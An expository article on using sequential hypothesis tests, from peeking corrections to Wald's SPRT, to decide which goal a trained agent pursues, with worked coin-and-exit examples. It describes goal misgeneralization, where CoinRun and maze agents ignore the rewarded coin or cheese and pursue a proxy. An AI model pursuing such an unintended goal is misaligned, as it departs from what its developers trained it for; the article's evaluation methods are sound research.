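# Sequential hypothesis tests for deciding which goal an agent is pursuing

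## Goals as rival predictions of behavior

A sequential hypothesis test is a statistical procedure for examining data one observation at a time and deciding after each one whether to draw a conclusion or continue. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the basic theory in the 1940s. It applies to any stream of observations, including the behavior of an artificial agent, a computer program that observes its surroundings and acts in them. To find out what goal a trained agent pursues, an evaluator can run trials one after another and record what the agent does until there is enough evidence to reject a claim, such as the claim that the agent is trying to reach a coin. The evaluator needs enough trials to make a wrong answer unlikely, without running more than necessary.

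A *goal hypothesis* is a claim that the agent is pursuing a particular goal, such as getting a coin, expressed as probabilities for what it will do on each trial if the claim is true. The test can't start without these probabilities. They turn two goals into rival predictions, so the agent's behavior can count for one and against the other.

### One behavior, two goals

Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and training adjusts it toward those that earn a numerical reward. Such an agent can end up pursuing a goal other than the one that was rewarded. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization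 in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right end, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is called *goal misgeneralization*. In new surroundings, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still explains the idea with the same coin example.

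In the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" required the same moves, so an observer could not have learned from watching the agent train which goal it was pursuing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if they have the same set of optimal policies under every condition that training includes. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The paper proves that if the two objectives differ enough outside the training conditions, and if training may return any agent that is optimal under those conditions, then it may return one that optimizes the wrong objective elsewhere. This shows only that such an outcome is possible. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, and the theorem does not establish which.

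Training can fail to separate two goals even when some training levels distinguish them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a mouse in a maze whose cheese usually lies in one corner. Only levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner". If the total reward in any level lies between 0 and 1, and one level in a hundred distinguishes the goals, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce that mouse. Experimental results have been better than this worst case. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the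 rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

Trials are useful to an evaluator when the candidate goals predict different behavior. Moving the coin separates "coin" from "right-hand end", but it does not rule out other goals, such as reaching the end wall. "Move to the wall" and "move right" predict the same behavior in every ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right, as "move right" predicted.

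Getting the coin can also be poor evidence of wanting it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. A coin often lies on the route to the right, and the small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the coin goal leads to the coin than rival goals do.

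### From a goal to probabilities

The claim "the agent pursues the coin" rules out almost nothing by itself, since an agent pursuing a coin may still take a wrong turn. To predict behavior, the claim needs a *behavioral model*, a rule that converts a goal into action probabilities. The usual model in this field came to goal inference through cognitive science. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) wanted to explain how people guess where a moving figure is going. Inverse planning means inferring a goal from observed actions, the reverse of planning actions to reach a goal.

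Their model works as follows. Every step costs the agent something until it reaches its goal. The value of an action is minus the expected cost of getting to the goal by way of that action, so a step along the shortest route has a higher value than a detour. The agent then chooses noisily, with better actions more likely:

P(action) = exp(b × value of the action) / sum of exp(b × value) over all available actions

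This is the Boltzmann, or softmax, rule, and b is its *rationality parameter*. At b = 0, all actions are equally likely whatever the goal. As b grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the actions is proportional to the probability of the actions given the goal times the goal's prior probability. Wald-type tests need only the probability of the actions given the goal.

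Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animated paths through simple mazes and asked them, at chosen moments, which of three marked goals the figure was heading for. In one maze, the way around an obstacle was essentially the shortest path to both goal A and goal B. People rated the two about equally likely until the figure had passed the obstacle, when a single step toward one of them was enough for people to decide. When the obstacle had a gap in it, people rated B as less likely much earlier, because a figure heading for B would have gone through the gap. The model's predictions closely matched these shifts. The experiment can't show that people's judgments were right, but it illustrates that a step is evidence about a goal when, and only when, its probability differs between the candidate goals.

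*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one argument for the exponential form. Of all the ways of choosing that achieve a given average reward, the Boltzmann rule is the most random, meaning it has the highest entropy, and b is set by how well the agent does. The rule therefore adds no further assumption about the agent's habits, which makes it a sensible default but doesn't show that it is true. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as an equally intuitive alternative, in which the agent's values vary randomly on each occasion and it takes whichever option has the highest value at the time. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a cruder rule, epsilon-greedy, in which the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the rest.

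There is some evidence that trained agents roughly follow the Boltzmann rule. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) let maze agents choose between pairs of objects. They fitted one score per object and used the two-option version of the rule to predict which object an agent would choose more often, which was correct for 89.73% of the pairs held out from fitting. However, a statistical test depends on how much more often the agent chooses that object, which is harder to predict.

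### The coin and the exit

An example much simpler than CoinRun is enough to introduce the vocabulary of testing. An agent learned to solve mazes in which a coin always lay at the exit. On each trial, an evaluator now places the agent in the middle of a corridor, with the coin at one end and the exit at the other, and records which way it goes. Nothing carries over from one trial to the next, so the trials are independent given the goal.

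Suppose that under the coin goal, moving toward the coin is worth 1 more than moving toward the exit, and that b = 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. With two options, the Boltzmann rule reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−b × difference in value)), so the probability of a move toward the coin is 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Under the exit goal, the values are swapped and this probability drops to 0.2. A third candidate is that the agent heads for the nearest object. The coin and the exit are equally near, so both moves have the same value and the probability is 0.5 for any b.

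| Goal hypothesis | Probability of a move to the coin | Probability of a move to the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Exit | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest object | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An evaluator of a real agent would seldom know b, which complicates things a good deal. In the example b is given.

The *null hypothesis* is the one that a test tries to reject, which here is the coin goal. A *false rejection*, or type I error, happens when the test rejects the coin goal although the agent is pursuing the coin. A *missed rejection*, or type II error, happens when the test fails to reject the coin goal although the agent is pursuing something else. A very short test could watch two trials and reject the coin goal if the agent goes to the exit both times. A coin-seeking agent does this with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so false rejections are rare. An exit-seeking agent does it with probability 0.8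 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the test misses it 36% of the time. Watching five trials and going with the majority is more balanced, with a probability of about 0.058 for each error.

A test's designer limits the rate of false rejections to *alpha*, often 0.05, and the rate of missed rejections to *beta*. The two-trial test meets an alpha of 0.05, but the five-trial majority test slightly exceeds it. Beta must be defined against a specific alternative goal, because the miss rate depends on that goal. If the agent seeks the nearest object, the two-trial test fails to reject the coin goal 75% of the time, rather than 36%. Failing to reject the coin goal doesn't confirm it, especially after only two trials.

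The *likelihood ratio* is a more general summary of behavior than a count of moves. It is the probability of the observed behavior under one goal divided by its probability under another. For coin against exit, each move to the coin multiplies the ratio by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each move to the exit multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4. Since the trials are independent, these factors multiply, and the ratio after any number of trials is 4 raised to the power of (coin moves minus exit moves). If the agent goes to the coin six times and to the exit twice, the ratio is 4 to the fourth power, or 256, so the behavior is 256 times as probable under the coin goal as under the exit goal.

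The same eight trials provide much weaker evidence for the coin goal over the nearest-object goal. In this comparison, each move to the coin multiplies the ratio by 1.6 and each move to the exit multiplies it by 0.4, for a product of about 2.7. The evaluator can therefore nearly rule out the exit goal but has learned very little about whether the agent is pursuing the coin in particular.

A *stopping rule* determines after each trial, from the data so far, whether to stop the test. Two examples are "stop after eight trials" and "stop when the ratio of coin to exit reaches 16 or falls to 1/16." The second rule ends the test as soon as one object is two moves ahead, which may take two trials, or twenty if the agent keeps switching between objects.

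How long should a test take? The answer depends mostly on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL), the average log likelihood ratio per trial when the first of the two hypotheses is true. Logarithms turn the multiplying into adding. If the agent pursues the coin, then on 80% of trials the log ratio of coin to exit rises by ln 4 = 1.386, and on 20% it falls by the same amount:

KL(coin, exit) = 0.8 × ln 4 + 0.2 × ln(1/4) = 0.832

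With logarithms to base 2, the same quantity is 1.2 bits. With natural logarithms, the log ratio rises by 8.32 on average over ten trials, which corresponds to a ratio of about 4,100. Evidence separates the coin from the nearest object less than a quarter as fast, at 0.193 per trial if the agent is pursuing the coin. If the agent is instead heading for the nearest object, the evidence against the coin goal grows by 0.223 per trial. The coin and the exit give 0.832 in both directions only because their probabilities mirror each other.

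### Goals that predict the same behavior

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two hypotheses assign the same probabilities. This happens in the agent's training mazes, where the coin is at the exit and both goals predict the same moves. Each trial there multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1, so the ratio is still 1 after a million trials, and no statistical method, sequential or otherwise, can use those trials to tell which goal the agent is pursuing.

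When two hypotheses about an agent predict the same behavior, changing the trial can often distinguish them. On the corridor trials, an agent that seeks the nearest object is indistinguishable from one that picks at random, because both go to the coin half the time. If the exit is moved closer, the first agent favors the exit, while the second still picks at random. Langosco and colleagues, following earlier work by Amin and Singh, call this kind of ambiguity experimental. It lasts only as long as the experimenter keeps to the same situations.

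Other ambiguities go deeper. As Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out, two reward functions may induce exactly the same behavior, and then no number of demonstrations can tell them apart. For agents that follow the Boltzmann rule with a known b, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states precisely when this happens. Two rewards yield the same policy if and only if one turns into the other through a combination of two changes:

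- *Potential shaping* attaches a number to every place, pays the agent that number (discounted for delay) on arrival and takes it back on departure. In the corridor this shifts the values of both moves by the same amount. The difference stays at 1 and the probability stays at 0.8.
- *Redistribution over outcomes* moves reward between the possible results of a single action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

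An unknown b creates a further ambiguity, because the rule contains only the product of b and the value. Doubling every value and halving b leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the evaluator will use the answer. Skalse and colleagues observe that ambiguity does no harm when every reward compatible with the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. For example, an evaluator who only cares whether the agent will go for the coin can ignore potential shaping. Ambiguity becomes a problem when two goals predict the same behavior in every trial the evaluator can run but different behavior in the situations where someone will later use the agent, as in CoinRun.

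*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) notes that if a hundred goals produce only two behaviors, watching the agent reveals at most one bit about its goal. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An evaluator would then do well to merge the goals into two hypotheses, one for each behavior. The test rejects or retains all the goals in a hypothesis together.

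An evaluator with complete freedom to design trials could in principle identify an agent's goal, according to a result by Amin and Singh that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) summarizes. But the result requires severe assumptions: full observability, an agent that maximizes utility optimally, and perfect generalization to new environments. According to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), past behavior only partly determines what an agent will do in a new environment, because even a competent agent may hold beliefs about the world that the evaluator doesn't know.

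### What a rejection rejects

Suppose the agent goes to the exit ten times in a row. Under the coin hypothesis, the probability of that is 0.2 to the tenth power, about one in ten million, and any reasonable test rejects the hypothesis. But the 0.2 follows from the coin goal combined with the Boltzmann rule, the value of 1 and the b of 1.386, so the data count against the whole combination. The agent may have no interest in the coin, or it may pursue the coin but fail to recognize it against the corridor wall. Philosophers of science call this general problem the Duhem-Quine thesis, which holds that an experiment never tests a hypothesis without its auxiliary assumptions.

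*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the choice of behavioral model changes the conclusion about an agent's goal. The agent moves through a maze with three gems, some behind locked doors, and each key works only once. It wants the red gem, but it uses its key on the first door in the way without collecting the keys it will need afterward, and gets stuck at the second. Human observers recognized the goal as soon as the first door opened. At that step, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem still within reach without a key. A Boltzmann agent works out the value of every route in full and errs only in single actions, so under this model a bad plan for the red gem looks like a decent plan for the yellow one. A second model, whose agent plans only a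 few steps ahead, gave the red gem a high probability at the same moment, much as people did. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, had already criticized models with noise only in single actions for leaving out the difficulty of planning itself.

The corridor trials would not expose this kind of mistake. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.2 goes to its favored object 80% of the time, as does the Boltzmann agent with b = 1.386, so the KL between the two models is zero there. If the coin is made more attractive, so that the difference in value is 2, the Boltzmann agent goes to the coin with probability 0.94, while the epsilon-greedy agent stays at 0.8. An evaluator who chose the Boltzmann rule because it fit the corridor trials would therefore be relying on predictions about the new trials that the corridor trials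 did not test. For this reason, an evaluator who rejects the coin as the goal can accurately report only that the agent does not pursue the coin in the way the behavioral model describes.

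## How repeated looks at the data cause false rejections

The two-trial test's 4% rate of false rejections holds for an evaluator who decided beforehand to stop after two trials. Many evaluators would instead run a third trial if the first two didn't refute the coin goal, then a fourth, checking the result each time. If the agent does seek coins, each check is another chance to reject the coin goal wrongly, and the 4% covers only the first check.

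### What a p-value assumes

An ordinary significance test produces a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For the coin goal, the p-value is the probability that a coin-seeking agent would go to the exit at least as often as this agent did. After 20 trials, seven exit moves give a p-value of 0.087 and eight give 0.032, so a test with an alpha of 0.05 rejects the coin goal at eight exit moves but not at seven.

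Both p-values are valid only if the experiment was always going to last 20 trials. "At least as extreme" refers to results that could have happened, and the stopping rule determines which results those are. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) treats the schedule of looks as part of a study's design, because a p-value no longer has its stated error rate if the schedule changes. The rate of false rejections depends on the stopping rule, although many Bayesian statisticians deny that the evidence itself does.

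The false rejection rate in the corridor can be calculated exactly. Suppose the evaluator computes the p-value after every trial and rejects the coin goal the first time it is 0.05 or less. For a coin-seeking agent, the probability of a false rejection at the second trial is 4%. Rejection at the fourth trial, after three exit moves out of four, adds 1.3 percentage points. With later trials included, the total reaches 8.1% by the tenth trial and 11.1% by the twentieth. A single test after 20 trials would falsely reject the goal only 3.2% of the time. Repeated testing has a higher rate because an early run of exits can end the test before later trials dilute it.

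This practice is called *peeking*. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the standard figures for two-sided tests at the 5% level on normally distributed data, following earlier work by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969) and McPherson (1974). The chance of a false rejection rises from 5% with one look to 8% with two equally spaced looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 37% with a hundred and 53% with a thousand. Ten tests on separate data would give 40%, but ten looks give less because successive looks share most of their data, so their false rejections tend to occur together. The corridor figures are lower than Pocock's because only an excess of exits counts against the coin goal, and because exit moves come in whole numbers, which leaves most looks with an error rate well under 5%.

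Peeking also makes it easier to reject a false null, as *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* points out. When an agent seeks the nearest object, a single test after ten trials rejects the false null 62% of the time. Peeking after each of the ten trials raises this to 69%, but it also raises the false rejection rate from 3.3% to 8.1%.

### Why unlimited looks always succeed

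An evaluator who repeatedly checks the data, with no limit on the number of trials, will eventually reject a true goal with probability one. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), Robbins derived this from the law of the iterated logarithm.

The argument uses the *z-value*, which is the difference between the observed and expected number of exits, divided by its standard deviation. A coin-seeking agent should make 20 exit moves in 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 4, so 28 exits give a z-value of 2. At any one moment, the z-value of a true null is usually between −2 and 2. But it wanders, and the law describes how far. If n is the number of trials, the peaks of the z-value keep returning to the neighborhood of

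√(2 ln ln n)

forever. This curve grows without limit, so it eventually passes any fixed threshold, and the z-value then crosses the threshold too.

A rougher argument gives the same answer. The z-values after n trials and after 100n trials have a correlation of 0.1, because 99% of the data behind the later one is new. Each hundredfold increase in the number of trials therefore adds a nearly independent chance of a false rejection, so an evaluator who keeps testing indefinitely will eventually reject a true hypothesis. Using a significance level of 0.01 instead of 0.05 delays the false rejection but doesn't prevent it.

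How long the delay lasts depends heavily on the threshold. The curve is at 1.97 after a thousand trials and 2.29 after a million, but it doesn't reach 3 until about 10 to the power 39. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who said that the iterated logarithm grows "with fabulous slowness" and that it would take billions of years of sampling to be reasonably sure of a z-value of 3. Particle physicists can ignore the theorem because they require a z-value of 5 for a discovery, but it matters to an evaluator who works at the 5% level, since Pocock's figures show a seriously inflated false rejection rate after five looks. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which studies online experiments, likewise reports severe inflation at realistic sample sizes. It also considers a safeguard popular with people who run such experiments, which is to continue past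 a significant result until the sample is big enough to detect an effect of the size observed so far. This rule is equivalent to peeking with a fixed threshold.

### Exaggerated effects at early stops

Even a correct rejection can leave the evaluator with a wrong idea of how the agent behaves. The agent that seeks the nearest object goes to the exit half the time. If the evaluator peeks after every trial for up to ten trials, the tests that correctly reject the coin goal show an average exit share of 76%. More than a third of these tests stop after two trials, both of which ended at the exit. The evaluator could therefore mistake this agent for an exit-seeker, which goes to the exit 80% of the time.

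The tests that run to the end without a rejection err in the other direction, with an average share of 33%. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) describes the same pattern in clinical trials, where those that stop early overestimate a treatment's effect and those that stop late underestimate it.

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) measured this exaggeration in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* by comparing 91 medical trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment, divided by the risk without it) was 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials. If the other trials found that a treatment cut a risk by 20%, the stopped ones would typically find a cut of 43%.

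Several statisticians objected in letters to *JAMA* (2010). Berry, Carlin and Connor argued that sorting trials by whether they stopped early amounts to sorting them by their results, which guarantees a difference. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that bias is a property of a procedure, and that it is negligible when averaged over all the trials the procedure produces. This is a fair objection to using 0.71 as a measure of what stopping rules do to medical knowledge as a whole, but it applies much less when an evaluator has a single test and knows that it stopped early. Averaging also leaves a bias when tests are very short. In the corridor, the mean exit share over all the tests, stopped or not, is 63% rather than 50%.

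Simulations avoid this dispute because the true effect is known. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials and found that in a typical trial that stopped early, the true reduction in risk was about two thirds of the observed one. Stricter thresholds hardly reduced the overestimate. The amount of data mattered most, and it took about 250 events, such as heart attacks, to keep the overestimate below five percentage points. After stopping, an evaluator can run a fresh batch of fixed size and estimate the exit share from that batch alone, which is often not possible in a medical trial.

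### Boundaries that pay for the looks

The classical fixes let the evaluator look several times but require stronger evidence at each look, so the total probability of a false rejection stays at alpha. Statisticians call these *group-sequential* designs because the data arrive in groups.

Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every look. The evaluator first fixes the number of looks and the size of the groups, which should be roughly equal, then uses numerical integration to find the threshold the p-value must fall below. For an overall alpha of 0.05, this threshold is 0.0294 with two looks, 0.0158 with five and 0.0106 with ten. Pocock illustrates the effect of the stricter threshold with a lymphoma trial analyzed as if it had five planned looks. The last p-value was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so the difference between the treatments was "interesting but inconclusive".

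The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is very strict at first and relaxes later. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives the required z-value at look k of five as 2.04 × √(5/k). That is 4.56 at the first look and 2.04 at the last, close to the 1.96 of an ordinary two-sided test. Pocock's boundary requires 2.41 at every look.

Suppose the evaluator plans 50 corridor trials with a look after every ten. Turning the required p-values into counts gives the smallest number of exit moves that rejects the coin goal:

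| Trials so far | Unadjusted 5% test | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 20 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| 30 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| 40 | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| 50 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| **Overall chance of a false rejection** | 8.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

Both corrections keep the false rejection rate below the required 5% here, again because counts are whole numbers. Pocock's usually stops sooner, because an exit-seeking agent reaches Pocock's first threshold with probability 0.97 but O'Brien-Fleming's first threshold with probability only 0.38. The agent is almost certain to reach O'Brien-Fleming's second threshold. Pocock's boundary suits an evaluator who expects a large difference and wants to save trials, while O'Brien-Fleming's suits one who distrusts early data or wants the final test to be nearly as sensitive as a test with no earlier looks.

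After the first few looks, adding more saves little data. Pocock calculated that, for a test with 90% power, going from one look to five raises the maximum sample size by about 20% but cuts the average sample size by about 30% when the effect is real. Going from five looks to ten saves less than 3% more.

However, real trials do not always follow the planned schedule of looks. DeMets and Lan describe a trial of the heart drug propranolol with 3,837 patients and seven planned looks. At the sixth look, the test statistic was 2.82, above the O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 2.23, and the trial ended almost a year early. But the monitoring board had met on calendar dates rather than after equal numbers of deaths, and critics asked how the boundary would have changed if the board had called an extra meeting.

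*Alpha spending* was the response. The evaluator fixes a maximum number of trials and a function α(t), which states how much of alpha the test may have used up by the time a fraction t of those trials is complete. It starts at 0 and reaches alpha at t = 1. Two common choices, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function and z is 1.96 for an alpha of 0.05, imitate the older boundaries:

- O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z / √t)
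- Pocock type: α(t) = alpha × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Halfway through the test, the first spending function has used 0.006 of the 0.05 false-rejection probability, and the second has used 0.031. At the first look, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the probability of rejecting a true null is α(t₁). At the second, the evaluator sets it so that the probability of not rejecting a true null at the first look and then rejecting it at the second is α(t₂) − α(t₁). Later looks follow the same pattern. Neither the number of looks nor their timing has to be fixed in advance.

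An evaluator could abuse this freedom by scheduling extra looks whenever the results come close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that a determined evaluator can double the error rate in the worst case, but that with the usual spending functions the rate rises no more than it could reasonably rise by accident.

### Running more trials than planned

Evaluators of AI systems are especially prone to peeking, because another batch of prompts or episodes may take only a few minutes to run. They need not intend to deceive anyone. Robbins remarked that the experimenter who stops at a convenient moment and the statistician who is misled are often the same person. An evaluator who suspects that an agent doesn't want the coin, and keeps running episodes until the coin goal looks refuted, is using a rule that eventually rejects any true goal.

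Group-sequential designs transfer easily to this setting. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald et al., 2026) uses a Pocock-type design to compare AI models in batches of 100 examples, with the number of looks fixed beforehand. These designs don't allow for looks beyond the plan. Suppose the agent has made 16 exit moves in 50 trials, one short of Pocock's threshold at the fifth and last planned look. The boundary doesn't account for a sixth look, so testing another batch could raise the false rejection rate above alpha. Under alpha spending, all of alpha has been used by t = 1, so no later result, however extreme, can justify a rejection. The evaluator can start a new test on fresh trials, but if both tests use an alpha of 0.05, the chance that at least one falsely rejects the goal is nearly 10%. Some e-value methods avoid this problem because they need no planned maximum.

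Small extensions of a sample raise the false rejection rate less than unlimited looks do. Reinagel (2023), in *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, objects that the usual warnings assume unlimited extra data, or extra data after results that were far from significant. In the corridor, an evaluator who plans 20 trials and adds ten more only after exactly seven exits raises the false rejection rate from 3.2% to 3.9%. Broberg (2013), in *Sample size re-assessment leading to a raised sample size ...*, cites a proof that with normally distributed data, enlarging the sample does not raise the false rejection rate if, at the interim look, the test already has a better than even chance of ending in a rejection. The proof covers a larger sample followed by one final test, not repeated testing. Without such conditions, changing the sample size after seeing the results may double alpha, according to *Guidance on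 interim analysis methods in clinical trials*.

A trial can also collect more data than planned by accident, when the test statistic crosses a boundary while other episodes are still running. If the late results weaken the evidence for rejection, the rejection still stands in theory, because the design already counts every path that crosses the boundary as a rejection. DeMets and Lan concede that even statisticians may feel uneasy about this. Pocock considered the problem unresolved and suggested analyzing all the data in the ordinary way while acknowledging that a stopping rule had been used.

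### Peeking is not the only way to get a rejection

All of these repairs correct only for the number of looks. An evaluator's agent might make seven exit moves in 20 trials, for a p-value of 0.087. Running another batch and testing again is peeking, which a boundary chosen in advance can account for. The evaluator might instead review the recordings, decide that the agent was stuck against a wall in three of the trials where it ended up at the coin, and drop those trials. Seven exits in 17 trials give a p-value of 0.038. Or the evaluator might notice that five of the seven exits came in the ten trials with the coin on the left, and claim that the agent doesn't pursue coins on the left. Five exits in ten trials give a p-value of 0.033.

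Neither of these maneuvers involves an extra look, so a stricter threshold for looks doesn't address them. For this reason, Patra and Jha distinguish how often someone examines the data from which results they report and which analysis they choose. To guard against dropping trials, the evaluator can write an exclusion rule before seeing which way the agent went and apply it equally to coin moves and exit moves. The idea about coins on the left may well be true, but the evaluator can't test it with the same trials that suggested it and needs new ones.

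## The sequential probability ratio test for two goals

Group-sequential designs divide alpha among a planned number of looks at the data. Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) lets the evaluator check the data after every trial, with no planned maximum, because its thresholds apply to the likelihood ratio instead of the p-value.

The test came out of weapons research in the Second World War. According to *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was studying anti-aircraft fire against dive bombers and wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for ending an experiment early. The question went to the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, where the director, W. Allen Wallis, and the economist Milton Friedman saw that even a test designed for a fixed sample improves if it can end early. In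 the corridor, for example, a seven-trial majority test can stop as soon as the agent has gone to one object four times. Stopping then never changes the result, and it cuts the average length from 7 trials to 4.9.

Wallis and Friedman suspected that a test designed from the start for early stopping would do even better, and they took the idea to Wald. In a memoir quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wallis wrote that Wald first guessed such tests would be less powerful than existing ones, then phoned a day later to say they were more powerful and explain how to make them. The US authorities kept the results secret for a time, and Wald published them in 1945.

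### The stopping rule and its thresholds

Let the coin goal be the null hypothesis and the exit goal the alternative. From here on, the likelihood ratio is exit against coin, so each exit move multiplies it by 4, each coin move divides it by 4, and large values count against the coin. The evaluator picks a lower threshold A, below 1, and an upper threshold B, above 1. After every trial:

- if the ratio is B or more, stop and reject the coin goal;
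- if the ratio is A or less, stop and accept the coin goal over the exit goal;
- otherwise, run another trial.

Wald's thresholds follow from a short argument. Take any sequence of moves that ends in rejection. The ratio at its end is at least B, so an exit-seeking agent is at least B times as likely to produce that sequence as a coin-seeking agent. Adding up all such sequences gives

P(reject coin, if the agent seeks the exit) ≥ B × P(reject coin, if the agent seeks the coin)

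The right-hand probability is the false rejection rate. The left-hand one is 1 minus the missed rejection rate, because the test is certain to end eventually: a long enough run of moves to the same object ends it, and such a run will turn up sooner or later. The same argument at the lower threshold gives a second inequality, so

false rejection rate ≤ (1 − missed rejection rate) / B

missed rejection rate ≤ A × (1 − false rejection rate)

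If the ratio always landed exactly on a threshold, both would be equalities. Setting the two rates to alpha and beta and solving for the thresholds then gives

B = (1 − beta) / alpha and A = beta / (1 − alpha)

With alpha and beta both 0.05, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. The ratio in the corridor is always a power of 4. Since 16 is below 19 and 64 is above it, the test stops when one object is three moves ahead.

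The ratio usually jumps past a threshold, so Wald's formulas don't quite guarantee the chosen error rates. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, state that the false rejection rate is still at most alpha / (1 − beta), the missed rejection rate is at most beta / (1 − alpha), and their sum is at most alpha + beta. In the example, either rate could in principle reach 5.26%. Thresholds of 1/alpha and beta, here 20 and 1/20, keep both rates within their limits. In the corridor, both these thresholds and Wald's require a lead of three, so the choice between them makes no difference.

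The error rates can be calculated exactly because the ratio can only end at 64 or 1/64. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) points out that when each observation multiplies or divides the ratio by the same number, the inequalities become equalities at the values where the ratio stops. Solving them with 64 and 1/64 gives 1/65, or 1.5%, for both errors. This rate doesn't depend on how long the test took, so a lead of three after 21 trials is as strong evidence as three identical moves at the start.

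### The expected number of trials

The length of the test varies, so the evaluator needs its average. *Wald's identity* supplies it. If each trial adds an independent random amount to a running total, always with the same distribution, and the stopping rule uses only past and present data, then

expected total at stopping = expected number of trials × expected amount per trial

To see why, consider the tenth trial. Whether it takes place depends only on the results of the first nine, and its own outcome is independent of those. Its expected contribution is therefore the probability that the test reaches it times the average amount per trial. The same holds for every other trial, and the probabilities of reaching each trial add up to the expected number of trials.

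For a coin-seeking agent, the coin's lead over the exit grows by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per trial on average. The lead at the end is 3 with probability 64/65 and −3 with probability 1/65, so its mean is 2.91. Dividing this by 0.6 gives an expected length of 4.85 trials. By symmetry, the expected length is the same for an exit-seeking agent. About 52% of tests end after three trials, 89% end within seven, and 2.5% need more than eleven.

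A fixed-length test that chooses the goal favored by most trials needs 7 trials to keep both error rates under 5%, and 11 to get them down to 1.5%. On average, the SPRT needs less than half as many trials as the 11-trial test.

Wald also gave an approximation for cases where an exact calculation is difficult. It assumes that the ratio ends exactly on a threshold. When the null is true,

expected number of trials ≈ [(1 − alpha) × ln((1 − alpha)/beta) − alpha × ln((1 − beta)/alpha)] / KL

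where KL is the divergence of the null from the alternative, 0.832 per trial in the corridor. With both errors at 0.05, this is 0.9 × ln 19 / 0.832, or 3.2 trials. The formula is useful for planning because it shows what determines the length. When both errors are small, the numerator is close to ln(1/beta), so halving beta adds only about 0.83 trials, whereas halving the KL doubles the length of the test.

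### Overshoot

The approximation gives 3.2, below the true average of 4.85, because the corridor ratio can't stop exactly at the threshold of 19. It jumps from 16 to 64, so the test is stricter than the evaluator requested and takes extra trials. Statisticians call the excess over the threshold *overshoot*. It is large here because each move carries a lot of evidence. If each move multiplied the ratio by only 1.1, the ratio would end close to the threshold and the approximation would be good.

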